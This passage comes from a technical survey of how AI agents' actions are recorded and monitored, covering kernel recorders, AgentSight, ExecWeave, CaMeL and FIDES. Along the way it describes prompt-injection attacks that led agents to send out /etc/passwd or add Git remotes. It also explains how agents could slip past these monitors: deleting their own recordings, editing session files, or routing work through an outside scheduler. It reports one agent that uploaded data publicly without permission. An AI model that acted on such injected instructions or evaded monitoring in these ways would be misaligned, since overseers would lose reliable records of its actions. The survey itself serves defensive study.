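Kernel recording can also produce false paths, which show data flows that never happened. Suppose one user's program prints customer data to a terminal, and another user later types a command at the same terminal. If the recorder treats the terminal as an ordinary file, the command appears to derive from the customer data.

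Kimm and colleagues built Improv, an extension of eAudit, to correct these errors during recording:

- **Missing names.** A read event identifies a file only by its descriptor, a number that the process uses for an open file. If the log says that process 4,312 read from descriptor 7, Improv looks up that descriptor in `/proc`, where Linux lists information about running processes, and finds customers.csv. It finds a process's program and parent in the same way.
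- **Changing names.** Improv gives each file, pipe or socket an identifier based on the kernel's own data about it. Both ends of a pipe get the same identifier, even if a program changes their descriptors.
- **False paths.** Improv uses separate names for a terminal's input and output.
- **Wrong order.** A shared counter in the kernel numbers every event. A new process can start work before the kernel has finished reporting its creation, so Improv matches the two reports before it adds the process to the graph.

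These lookups need a running machine, so Improv can't repair the old DARPA recordings. Kimm and colleagues tested Improv on a disk search, a web server and a database, which together produced 62.7 million events. eAudit alone left 182 of 290 processes and about 4,800 files, pipes and sockets unidentified, and put 2.2 million events out of order. Improv resolved all but five of these cases. The five were short-lived objects it couldn't reliably recover from the kernel.

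Improv's "2.4% additional overhead" is the increase in the recorder's own processor use, from 3.1% to 5.5% of the time the applications used. With Improv, the applications took 17.4% longer than without recording, compared with 16.6% longer with eAudit alone, so most of the slowdown came from eAudit's recording.

Kimm and colleagues measured how many gaps Improv filled, but they didn't compare the recovered names with an independent record or report how many false paths it removed. Improv can't restore an event that the recorder dropped, and it depends on the kernel's information being genuine.

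Even a recorder that captures every access can fail to show who was responsible. An agent's control loop may start days before anyone turns on recording, so a log from eAudit alone could show that an unidentified process started a script.

### Agent workloads

Neither Mao and colleagues nor Kimm and colleagues tested their systems with an AI agent. An agent often waits several seconds for the model and then runs a burst of commands, and the number of system calls in the burst depends on the commands. In Mao and colleagues' tests, compiling a large software project produced about 15,000 system calls per second and caused no losses, while the disk search produced 1.1 million. An agent that compiles code probably produces calls at a rate closer to the first, but several agents searching the same machine at once could come closer to the second.

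Tests with agents have so far concentrated on speed. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, which took 4.5–8.0% longer while their kernel recorder linked the agent's model calls to files and processes. They report no rate of lost events and say they have not yet measured how often the recorder makes a false link or misses a real one. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a recorder designed for agents with bursts of activity on two kinds of processor and measured a slowdown of 0.2–3.5%.

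The shop could check for losses on its own machine with a method like the one Houssel and colleagues used. While the agent is busy, a separate program could open a test file 10,000 times, and the shop could then count the matching records.

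## AgentSight: linking a model's messages to system activity

Even if a kernel recorder captures every event, its record may not show why any of them happened. In the orders run, the kernel's record shows that customers.csv was read, but the request is in the agent's log. AgentSight, an open-source recorder, collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent and tries to match each system event to the model's message that led to it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues described the first version in *AgentSight* (August 2025).

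AgentSight gives the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a web page containing planted instructions and adds a backdoor instead. An application-level trace shows that a tool ran a script successfully, and a kernel record shows that a shell wrote to a file. Both records would look much the same if the agent had done the work properly.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent already had the correct data on its machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A kernel record could show the upload, but an investigator would need the model's messages to learn the reason.

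### Reading messages at the encryption boundary

An agent normally connects to its model provider over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. To send a message, the agent's program passes readable text to a function in an encryption library, such as `SSL_write` in OpenSSL. The function encrypts the text and passes the result to the kernel. `SSL_read` decrypts the replies. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to these two functions, as DeepFlow can, and copies the text before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

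Model providers often send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, and AgentSight's background program reassembles them. It can then store prompts and responses without the wrapper that Flowcept needs around each model client.

Zheng and colleagues call these messages the agent's "intent". However, Bühler and colleagues point out that some providers encrypt the model's reasoning separately, so the agent's own log contains actions but no reasoning. Reading the text before TLS encrypts it doesn't remove this separate encryption, so AgentSight would record which command the model requested but not the reasoning that came before it.

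### Following the agent's process tree

A second set of probes, in the kernel, records events such as process starts, file opens and network connections. AgentSight's filter starts with the agent's process and adds each descendant process as it starts, and the kernel passes on only events from these processes. A fixed filter that recorded only `git` commands would miss an agent that did the same job with other programs.

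This leaves fewer events to fill the buffer, but a single command from the agent can still cause a burst of them inside the tree. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many events AgentSight loses.

The filter also excludes effects that the agent causes through a process outside its tree. Suppose the script in the orders run scheduled a job to send customers.csv to the outside server every hour. The machine's scheduler, which was running before the agent started, would launch that job. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss such a job, but they didn't test this.

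Cui and colleagues point out that the AgentSight paper doesn't specify how to follow data from a file to an unrelated process that reads it later. Their own recorder labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens the file. In a test, the recorder traced a scheduled job back to the conversation in which the agent had set up the job.

### The three linking signals

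AgentSight uses three signals to decide which model reply led to a system event:

- **Process descent.** The event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time.** The event happened shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the arguments of a later system call.

The thread labels and sequence numbers that DeepFlow uses to join network requests can't make this link.

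The table shows the three signals applied to the orders run, with a 500-millisecond window. The times are invented. The model's reply contains only a command to run an existing script on orders.csv.

| Event | Time after the reply | Descends from the agent | Inside the window | Text matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script starts | 0.05 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It opens orders.csv | 0.2 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
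| It opens customers.csv | 0.3 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| It connects to the server | 2.5 s | Yes | No | No |
| It creates report.md | 3.9 s | Yes | No | No |

Only process descent links the agent to the outside server connection. That is enough to show that the agent's script made the connection. If the agent had received several replies and started several scripts by then, AgentSight would need to match this script's process to the reply that led to it. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how AgentSight combines signals that conflict.

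If the model had written the script during the run, its reply would contain the name customers.csv and probably the server's web address. The file name would match, but the web address might not, because a program passes the kernel a numeric address when it opens a connection. To match the address, the recorder would also need the name the program had looked up. Bühler and colleagues' system gets these names from recorded network traffic.

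Matching text can mislead too. Many projects contain a file called README.md, and an agent may open one shortly after a reply that mentions a different one. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also call the linking "heuristic", which is a more accurate description. ExecWeave deals with wrong attribution in more detail.

### A second model as the trace reader

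AgentSight turns the linked events into a log and puts the log in a prompt for a second model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. It works in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but a leak may be over before the assessment arrives.

Zheng and colleagues chose a model because fixed rules detect only patterns that someone has thought of. In the orders run, the second model would receive both the request to summarise orders.csv and the event in which the script opened customers.csv. It could flag the opening of customers.csv as unexplained by the request, even if no one had written a rule about customer data.

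Using a model to judge an agent's log is also unreliable. Bühler and colleagues warn that the model may give different answers about the same log, miss details or follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Planted instructions are a particular concern here because the trace can contain the same web page that misled the agent. If another company hosts the second model, sending it the trace may also disclose customer data.

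Fixed rules are easier to test. Bühler and colleagues ran a coding agent 50 times on tasks that came with a folder of guidance. In half the runs, the guidance directed the agent to a malicious script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and rules based on system calls detected 14 of those attacks. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

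All four missed attacks added an outside destination to the settings of Git, the version-control program. Each change was inside the agent's permitted folder, so it broke no rule. A model given the user's request might have flagged the new destination as suspicious, but nobody has tested AgentSight on these attacks.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the AgentSight paper, tested a different kind of model-based check. In one configuration, a model decided whether to allow each of an agent's tool calls. It left 70 of 114 rule violations uncorrected and wrongly interfered in 28 of 76 permitted sequences of actions. That model received only the tool calls, so AgentSight's reader, which has more evidence, may do better. ActPlane itself enforces its rules with fixed checks in the kernel.

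### Overhead on Claude Code

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues published measurements from five runs per condition on similar tasks, using a newer version of Claude Code and a different machine.

| Task | Without AgentSight, 2025 | With AgentSight, 2025 | Overhead, 2025 | Overhead, 2026 |
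|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Mean of the three percentages | | | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The 2025 paper claims an overhead below 3%. This holds for the mean, but two of the three tasks had an overhead of 3% or more. The identical means are reassuring, but they match partly by coincidence, since the individual figures differ a good deal.

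An agent's running time also varies between runs of the same task. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks ten times with monitoring and ten times without. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. For eight of the 12 tasks, the median run was faster with monitoring, which the monitoring can't have caused.

Even if the standard deviation were only 7% of the average time, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is more than any overhead Zheng and colleagues measured. Compilation times probably vary less, because compilation involves little waiting for a model. The measurements suggest that AgentSight doesn't slow an agent greatly, but three runs are too few to distinguish an overhead of 3% from one of zero or 8%.

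The documentation for version 1.0.29 of *AgentSight*, which is published by the open-source group eunomia-bpf, describes the result as "less than 3% CPU overhead". But Zheng and colleagues measured how long whole tasks took, not processor use. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so a recorder could use considerably more processor time without delaying the task much. The paper also doesn't report the resources needed to run the second model.

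### Three case studies

In the first case study, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. The instruction presented this as a necessary build step, and the agent complied. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the request for the page to the transmission of the file, and merged them into 37. The second model classified this as an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions didn't fit the task.

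In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments. Each time, the tool returned an error, the agent passed the error to its model, and the model requested the same call again. The second model identified the loop and its cause from the record. A trace from inside the application could probably have shown this too, since the model calls and the tool's errors passed through the agent's code.

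In the third case, six coding agents worked on one project, and AgentSight's record contained 3,153 events after merging. It showed agents waiting for one another's work and repeatedly retrying when another agent had locked a file. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more distinct roles would save time and model costs, but they didn't rerun the project to check.

These cases show that AgentSight can collect useful evidence, but not how reliable it is. Merging 521 events into 37 made the trace shorter to read, but the paper doesn't say whether the merged events kept every important detail. Zheng and colleagues also didn't measure:

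- **False alarms.** They report no set of harmless sessions on which to count how often the second model suspects an attack.
- **Missed attacks.** They report one attack, which the second model detected.
- **Wrong links.** They didn't compare AgentSight's links with an independent record of which reply caused which event.

A useful test would include many harmless sessions, because attacks are likely to be rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains an attack, and the second model flags every attack and 2% of harmless sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would flag ten attacks and about 200 harmless sessions, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false.

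### How stable the two boundaries are

Zheng and colleagues argue that AgentSight should need less maintenance than code inside an agent, because system calls and network protocols change much more slowly than agent frameworks. The argument is a good one as it applies to the kernel probes, because Linux developers try not to break existing programs. The system calls for opening a file or starting a program therefore rarely change in ways that affect a recorder.

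The argument is weaker for the model's messages, because to read them AgentSight has to find the encryption functions inside whatever program the agent's developer releases. This is easy when the agent uses a shared copy of OpenSSL, where the functions have known names. But a developer can build the encryption library into the agent's program and remove the names, which makes the functions harder to find.

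According to eunomia-bpf's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), AgentSight's message recorder captured nothing from a new version of Claude Code in early 2026, even though the kernel interface hadn't changed, until the developers found another way to locate the functions it monitors. The developers also warned that the recorder might cut off very large requests, which matters because agents often resend the whole conversation with each message.

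Other recorders that read messages this way have similar problems. Sivko (2026), in *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, reports that the method works well with OpenSSL but is much less straightforward with rustls, an encryption library for Rust programs. Alibaba Cloud has a different recorder, also called AgentSight. For Claude Code versions built with the software Bun, it can read messages only from version 2.1.113 onwards, according to Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight*.

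Alibaba Cloud's recorder also captures only messages to listed web addresses. By default, the list covers Alibaba Cloud's own model service and OpenAI's. An operator who uses another provider has to add its address, or the recorder will have no messages from that provider to link to system activity.

Finding the encryption functions and capturing the traffic may still not produce a record of a model call. For example, according to the AgentSight documentation, the code editor Cursor sends its model traffic in a format that AgentSight can't interpret.

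AgentSight takes less work to use than application-level instrumentation. When Claude Code changed, eunomia-bpf could repair the recorder once for everyone, while Flowcept's users have to instrument each of their own tools. But an update to the agent can stop AgentSight from recording messages even if the shop hasn't changed any code. Kernel events would still arrive, so the shop would need to check that new model messages were appearing too.

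### Who can reach the recorder

Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight observes as "tamper-proof". eunomia-bpf's project page for *AgentSight* from autumn 2025 uses both that term and the weaker "tamper-resistant". The documentation for version 1.0.29 claims only that kernel events are independent of the application's own logging, which is easier to defend.

As with CamFlow, an agent with administrator rights could switch the recording off, but in AgentSight's recording mode the agent keeps running under an ordinary account. In *ActPlane*, Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who control the kernel or have permission to load eBPF programs. Cui and colleagues also assume that the kernel and the privileged program that loads their recorder can be trusted.

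An agent may be able to reach the stored record more easily than the probes. By default, version 1.0.29 saves each recording as a database file in the current folder, which is often the project folder where the agent works. On Linux, a program with permission to change a folder's contents can usually delete a file there, even if the administrator owns it. An agent cleaning up temporary files could therefore delete the record of its own session. The operator can protect recordings by moving them to a place the agent's account can't write to, but the agent could still delete them before then.

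The recordings also need protection from other readers because they can contain prompts, responses, file paths and web request headers. The headers may include the credentials the agent uses to reach its model provider.

### Session files in the 2026 releases

The live view in version 0.2.25 of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, released in 2026, loaded kernel probes and needed administrator rights. That version's documentation listed more kinds of file activity than the paper's examples, including writing, renaming and deleting files.

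By version 1.0.29, the live view could also run without kernel probes, including on Windows and macOS. If it can't load the probes, it takes snapshots of running processes and reads session files, the conversation logs that agents such as Claude Code and Codex write. If the report commands find no saved recording, they show a warning and use the session files instead. For Cursor, session files are the only source.

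This makes the tool usable on many more machines, and the files are sufficient for finding which tasks used the most tokens. But a session file is a disclosed record, which the agent may be able to edit.

The same version of AgentSight could therefore produce two different reports on the shop's orders run. If kernel recording was switched on before the run, the report could include the opening of customers.csv and the connection to the outside server. A report based only on session files would normally include neither.

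## ExecWeave: which process carried out which tool call

A recorder that links a tool call to the wrong process can attribute one agent's action to another. Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that this can do more damage than leaving the call unlinked. Their recorder, also called ExecWeave, keeps the agent's reports separate from what was observed on the machine. It marks every guessed link between the two as inferred, and it makes no link if more than one process fits.

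### Reported events and observed events

ExecWeave collects an agent's reports through hooks, which are small programs that an agent such as Claude Code runs at set points, and through adapters for agent frameworks. The reports cover prompts, tool calls and results. A separate collector records processes, files and network connections. ExecWeave writes the agent's reports and the collector's records to different files. An optional step combines both sets of events in a third file and adds the links inferred between them. The original files stay unchanged, so an investigator who doubts a link can check the evidence for it.

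The separation matters because the agent's report of a command doesn't prove that any process ran it. Similarly, if a hook supplies a file's contents, that doesn't prove that the agent read the file from disk.

ExecWeave has two main collectors. The portable one works on Linux, macOS and Windows. It lists the running processes and their connections at regular intervals, and the operating system notifies it when files change but doesn't identify the process that changed them. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use `strace`, which traces a program's system calls and can therefore link each opened file to a process. Both collectors follow the command that ExecWeave started and its descendants, so, like AgentSight, they can miss work that the agent hands to an outside scheduler.

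### The linking rule

For each shell command in the agent's reports, ExecWeave looks for the process that ran it:

1. It opens a time window when the agent declares the command. The window closes after three seconds by default, or sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command.
2. It collects the processes that the collector saw starting in the window and that match the command.
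3. If exactly one process matches, ExecWeave links the tool call to it. Otherwise it abstains.

If *K*(*s*) is the set of matching processes for the command *s*, the rule is

link(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and no link otherwise.

ExecWeave labels each link as inferred and non-causal, and gives it a score between 0.80 and 0.95 based on the kind of match. The score is not a probability, and ExecWeave never uses it to choose between two processes.

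The matching is loose. A process qualifies if its program has the same name as the program in the command, even if the two are in different folders. The command `python summarise.py orders.csv` therefore matches any Python process that starts in the window, whatever script that process runs. A process can also qualify on its arguments alone.

The window applies only to the start of the process. In the AgentSight example, the script contacted the outside server 2.5 seconds after the model's reply, too late for AgentSight's time signal. ExecWeave would only have to link the script's process to the tool call. Any connection the collector attributed to that process would then belong to the same call, however late it came.

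### One candidate, two candidates and a missed process

Suppose the agent in the orders run declares the command above. Earlier in the session, it started a background job that periodically launches Python to refresh a chart. The table shows three things that could happen in the next few seconds.

| Python processes that start | Processes the collector sees | ExecWeave's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
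| The script (4,312) | 4,312 | Links the call to 4,312 | Correct |
| The script (4,312) and the chart job (4,320) | Both | Abstains | The question stays open |
| The script (4,312) and the chart job (4,320) | Only 4,320 | Links the call to 4,320 | Wrong |

Wong and Chen call the third case false uniqueness. The rule finds only one candidate because the collector missed the other. The graph then links the tool call to whatever the chart job did. The script's own effects, if the collector recorded them at all, have no link to the call.

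How often this happens depends on the collector. Suppose both processes start in the window, and the collector sees the script with probability *a* and the chart job, independently, with probability *b*. Wong and Chen don't calculate the odds, but they follow from the rule:

- Correct link: *a*(1 − *b*)
- Wrong link: (1 − *a*)*b*
- No link: *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the script is so brief that the collector records it only half the time, while the chart job runs long enough to be recorded every time, ExecWeave makes the wrong link in half of these cases and no link in the other half. If the collector missed nothing, ExecWeave would never make a link in these cases.

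Abstaining can also miss correct links. If summarise.py starts a second Python process within the window to draw a chart, both processes match and ExecWeave links neither, even though both belong to the same tool call. ExecWeave also abstains on some commands that contain shell control syntax, possibly including common ones such as `cd shop && python summarise.py`. Wong and Chen don't report how often the rule abstains in real agent sessions.

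ExecWeave tested the rule on synthetic event streams. The rule abstained when several processes matched, whereas a version that had to pick the nearest one made false links. When the true process was removed and one lookalike was left, the rule could link the tool call to the lookalike. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these tests, so there is no evidence yet that ExecWeave's more elaborate matching helps.

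### Evidence grades

ExecWeave can also report findings, each of which cites connections in its graph, and it grades the evidence for them.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A system call record identifies the process and carries a causal label |
| B | Periodic sampling identifies the process, and the record carries a causal label |
| C | The event occurred during the session, or the record carries a non-causal label |
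| D | ExecWeave inferred the connection |
| U | The evidence is missing or ExecWeave can't classify it |

ExecWeave checks for inference first, so an inferred link gets a D even though it also has a non-causal label. A finding gets the weakest grade among the connections it cites. With `strace` running, the finding that process 4,312 contacted the outside server could get an A. The finding that the agent's tool call led to that contact also relies on the inferred link, so it would get a D.

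The grades describe how ExecWeave got the evidence, not how serious the event was. A leak of the whole customer list could get a D, while opening a harmless temporary file could get an A. The grades also don't authenticate the evidence, because a false event with the right labels would still get an A.

### What sampling misses

The portable collector can cause false uniqueness because it records only the processes that are running when it takes a snapshot. To measure how many it misses, Wong and Chen had a program start a child process at a random moment, keep its own record of the child, and open a network connection for about as long as the child ran. They tested eight lifetimes and six sampling intervals, with 30 runs of each combination.

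An idealised formula gives a baseline. If the collector takes an instantaneous snapshot every *T* milliseconds, a process that lives for *L* milliseconds and starts at a random moment has a detection probability of

*P* = min(1, *L*/*T*).

A process that lives at least as long as the interval between snapshots must be running during one of them. A process with a shorter lifetime of *L* milliseconds is running during a snapshot only if it starts in the *L* milliseconds before that snapshot. This derivation isn't in the paper, but it can be compared with the paper's measurements.

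| Median lifetime | Interval | Runs in which the collector saw the process | Measured rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 | 60% | 82% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 0% | 3% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 | 57% | 72% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 | 70% | 61% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 | 43% | 53% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% |

Five of the six predictions fall within the paper's 95% confidence intervals, though the one for 36 milliseconds is barely inside. The prediction in the first row falls outside its interval of 42% to 75%. Delays in scheduling the collector can lengthen the gap between snapshots, which matters most when the gap is meant to be short. The lifetimes are also slightly too long for this purpose, because the parent process measured them from launch until it had finished waiting for the child.

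The formula predicts about one detection in 30 runs, and at that rate 37% of 30-run experiments would have none, so the zero in the second row doesn't mean that detection was impossible.

Shortening the interval helps only up to a point. The version that Wong and Chen tested treats any setting below 20 milliseconds as 20, and opening and copying customers.csv takes only milliseconds. According to *TraceLab* (2026), which measured coding agents at work, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second but accounted for under 1% of total tool time. Calls of more than a minute made up 4.9% of the calls and 92% of the time. A sampling collector could therefore cover almost all of an agent's tool time and still miss many of its calls.

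The usual alternative is to record each process as it starts. According to the documentation for Velociraptor (2022), a tool for investigating computers, listing processes periodically uses few resources but may miss short-lived ones, while a live feed of start events is more accurate. Arch Linux's *execsnoop.bt(8)* describes an eBPF program that provides such a feed, but only the administrator can run it. ExecWeave's portable collector doesn't need administrator rights.

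### Why the overhead figures look so different

Wong and Chen measured the portable collector's overhead on a program that writes, reads and hashes files and starts child processes. Each pair of runs did the same work, one with recording and one without.

| Workload | File operations | Median time without recording | Median time with recording | Median overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 64 rounds | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
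| Medium | 4,000 rounds | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| Long | 20,000 rounds | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The times include starting and stopping the collector, which probably explains much of the first figure. A delay of 0.4 seconds at the start would hardly matter in a session of several minutes, but recording also added time after the start. Going from the medium workload to the long one added 2.8 seconds without recording and 4.3 seconds with it. Wong and Chen say these results don't support calling the collector low-overhead.

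Zheng and colleagues reported a mean overhead of 2.9% for AgentSight, but they timed whole agent tasks, which include waiting for the model. Recording has little effect on this waiting, so if local work takes up a fraction *f* of a task and the recorder slows that work by *r*, the whole task slows by roughly *f* × *r*.

Estimates of *f* vary widely:

- Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open-weight models on five sets of tasks. Tools took 2–29% of the time. The highest shares came from tasks with many web requests, which also involve waiting.
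- *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) attributes 39% of the time in coding tasks to local commands, but only 10.5% of the time in web searches to local work.
- Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, found that tools took 13–24% of the time in coding tasks. They also counted the time needed to start the container and the agent, which took 31–48%.

If local work took 62.3% longer, as it did in the long workload, a task that spends 2% of its time on local work would take about 1% longer, and one that spends 39% would take about 24% longer. These figures are rough because an agent's tools may load the collector less than Wong and Chen's file-heavy program did.

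Waiting may not explain the whole difference in overhead between the two recorders. AgentSight's smallest overhead, 0.4%, was on the compilation task, which probably involved a lot of local work. AgentSight may itself add less overhead, but nobody has published a test of both recorders on the same work.

### One run with a real agent framework

Wong and Chen also tried ExecWeave on AutoGen, a framework in which several agents talk to one another. The agents used a small model running on the same machine through a program called Ollama. The run included four requests to the model and four responses. The collector detected the framework's process and its connection to Ollama, and ExecWeave combined the reports and observations into a graph with 60 nodes and 61 edges.

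The graph contained three links between agents and processes, and all the process references in the framework's reports led to the same process. This was correct, because the agents ran inside the framework. But if two agents share a process, a link to that process doesn't show which of them opened a file or contacted a server. The run shows that the parts of ExecWeave work together on one real example, but it is little evidence of how well the linking rule would work on an agent that runs many shell commands.

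### Replacing the guess with an identifier

The paper tested ExecWeave 0.8.25. Version 1.0.2, from 27 November 2026, has an additional method for Linux that doesn't rely on timing or on the text of a command. It uses cgroups, a kernel feature for managing processes in groups. A launcher with administrator rights starts each shell call in its own cgroup and writes the call's identifier to a signed log. An eBPF program records the cgroup of each event, and ExecWeave matches the event to the call.

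In the example with two Python processes, the chart job would be in the cgroup of the earlier call that started it. If the recorder missed the script, the new call would have too few events, but it wouldn't get the chart job's events by mistake. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng and colleagues had already given each shell command its own cgroup to limit its memory use, without changing the agent framework.

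The cgroup method relies on the agent's hook to supply the call identifier, so a faulty or malicious hook can supply the wrong one, and a command that bypasses the hook gets no cgroup. If a call sends work to a background program that an earlier call started, ExecWeave normally credits the work to the earlier call. The eBPF program can also lose events under load. The project's page gives no measurements of the method's accuracy or overhead.

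Context propagation is another way to match processes to tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can pass a trace identifier to every Bash command it runs. This links the command to the right tool call only if the command emits its own spans. A system-level recorder could in principle read the identifier when each process starts, but a malicious script could remove it before starting another program.

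### Remote tools, file contents and the integrity file

Even with better linking, ExecWeave can record only what happens on the local machine. If the shop's agent used an MCP server run by another company to summarise the orders, ExecWeave could record the call, the connection and the reply, but not which files the remote tool opened, whether it kept a copy of the orders, or whether it passed them to someone else. The same applies to a hosted model. In both cases, the shop would need records from the company that runs the service, and would have to trust them.

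ExecWeave can create an integrity file for a run, which a later check can use to detect changes to the evidence on the shop's own machine. By default, the file is in the same folder as the evidence, so a script that can write to that folder can change both. As with other hash-protected records, the shop would need to keep a copy of the integrity file elsewhere.

ExecWeave also doesn't track file contents. Even with `strace`, it records that a process opened customers.csv and whether the file was opened for reading or writing, but not which bytes the process then read or where they went. If the same process contacts an outside server, the graph shows both events and a possible route between them, but not whether any customer data was sent.

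## CaMeL and FIDES: labels that follow data through model calls

Agent logs and kernel records don't show which parts of a model's context (the text it receives) shaped its reply, so the safe assumption is that the reply depends on all of it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues adopt this rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) because they know of no precise way to follow data through a language model. Their system, FIDES, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL both try to keep the rule from marking every output as dependent on everything.

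### How dependencies spread through the context

The control loop resends the whole conversation with each model call, so the list of possible sources grows with every file the agent reads. For example, after the orders run, the user might ask the same agent to correct a spelling mistake in hours.txt, shorten suppliers.md and then add a holiday to hours.txt.

| Step | Files the model's next output may depend on |
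|---|---|
| The script's output enters the context | orders.csv, customers.csv |
| The agent reads and corrects hours.txt | orders.csv, customers.csv, hours.txt |
| The agent reads and shortens suppliers.md | All of these and suppliers.md |
| The agent adds a holiday to hours.txt | The same four files |

By the end, hours.txt and suppliers.md depend on each other, and both depend on the customer list. If a second agent reads hours.txt the next day, its context inherits all four possible sources.

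CamFlow records similar false dependencies when processes share memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the case where every piece of data carries every label, an extreme form of what Meta calls label creep. The record doesn't miss any dependencies, but rules based on it become unworkable. If the shop banned publishing anything derived from customers.csv, the agent couldn't put the new opening hours on the website.

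### How labels combine

Meta's Policy Zones attach information-flow labels to tables and web requests. CaMeL and FIDES attach them to each value an agent handles, so that reading a secret file doesn't have to restrict everything else in the conversation.

Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label. A trust label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a combined value keeps only the readers that all its sources allow. For example:

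- orders.csv: the owner, the accountant and an outside chart server
- customers.csv: the owner, the accountant and the support desk
- A summary of both: the owner and the accountant

In general, if *z* derives from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that respects both originals. A label can also be a list of sources. The join then merges the lists, which gives the lineage of each value.

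### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

Both systems are mainly defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or other data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the data. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
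2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. If the plan needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer becomes another labelled value.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

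In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends Bob a message.

| Step in the plan | Result | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Read the "general" channel | The messages | The channel |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | An address | The channel, through the quarantined model |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | A message | The address as above, and wording from the plan |

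The message's wording has no link to the channel, even though the agent had already read the channel. CaMeL can make this distinction because the plan, like a database query, specifies how each value depends on others. CaMeL still applies the cautious rule to the quarantined model, treating its answer as dependent on everything that model received.

If an attacker posts instructions in the channel, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The attacker still can't add a new tool call to the plan. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the misdirected message, but it would also block a legitimate message to Bob, because his real address comes from the same channel.

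### FIDES: hidden variables in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its steps one at a time, as in an ordinary agent. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its old label.

The planning model can pass the variable to another tool by name, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call. The planning model can also have a separate model, which has no tools, summarise the contents into a new variable. If it needs to read the contents itself, it can inspect the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the agent may no longer be able to use some of its tools.

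FIDES can also restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no on whether such a request exists. The emails are untrusted, but a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from them because the answer carries only one bit of information.

Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

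- **Trusted action.** Untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to call the tool, or any argument that the policy protects.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

Suppose the shop replaces its script with separate tools for reading files, summarising and sending, and labels the two files with the lists of permitted readers above. A summary of orders.csv alone could go to the chart server, even if the agent had also stored customers.csv in a variable. A summary of both files would break the permitted-flow rule. If the whole context had a single label, the summary of orders.csv alone would break the rule too.

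FIDES's successor, Prudentia, would nevertheless allow the second summary in some cases, because its policy for tools that send data requires only one of the two rules to hold. If the model hasn't read any untrusted data, the policy assumes the user intended whatever the model decides to send. But the user in the orders run never mentioned an outside server, and a model can choose one by mistake. To protect its customers, the shop would have to require a permitted flow for every send.

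### AgentDojo: attacks stopped and tasks lost

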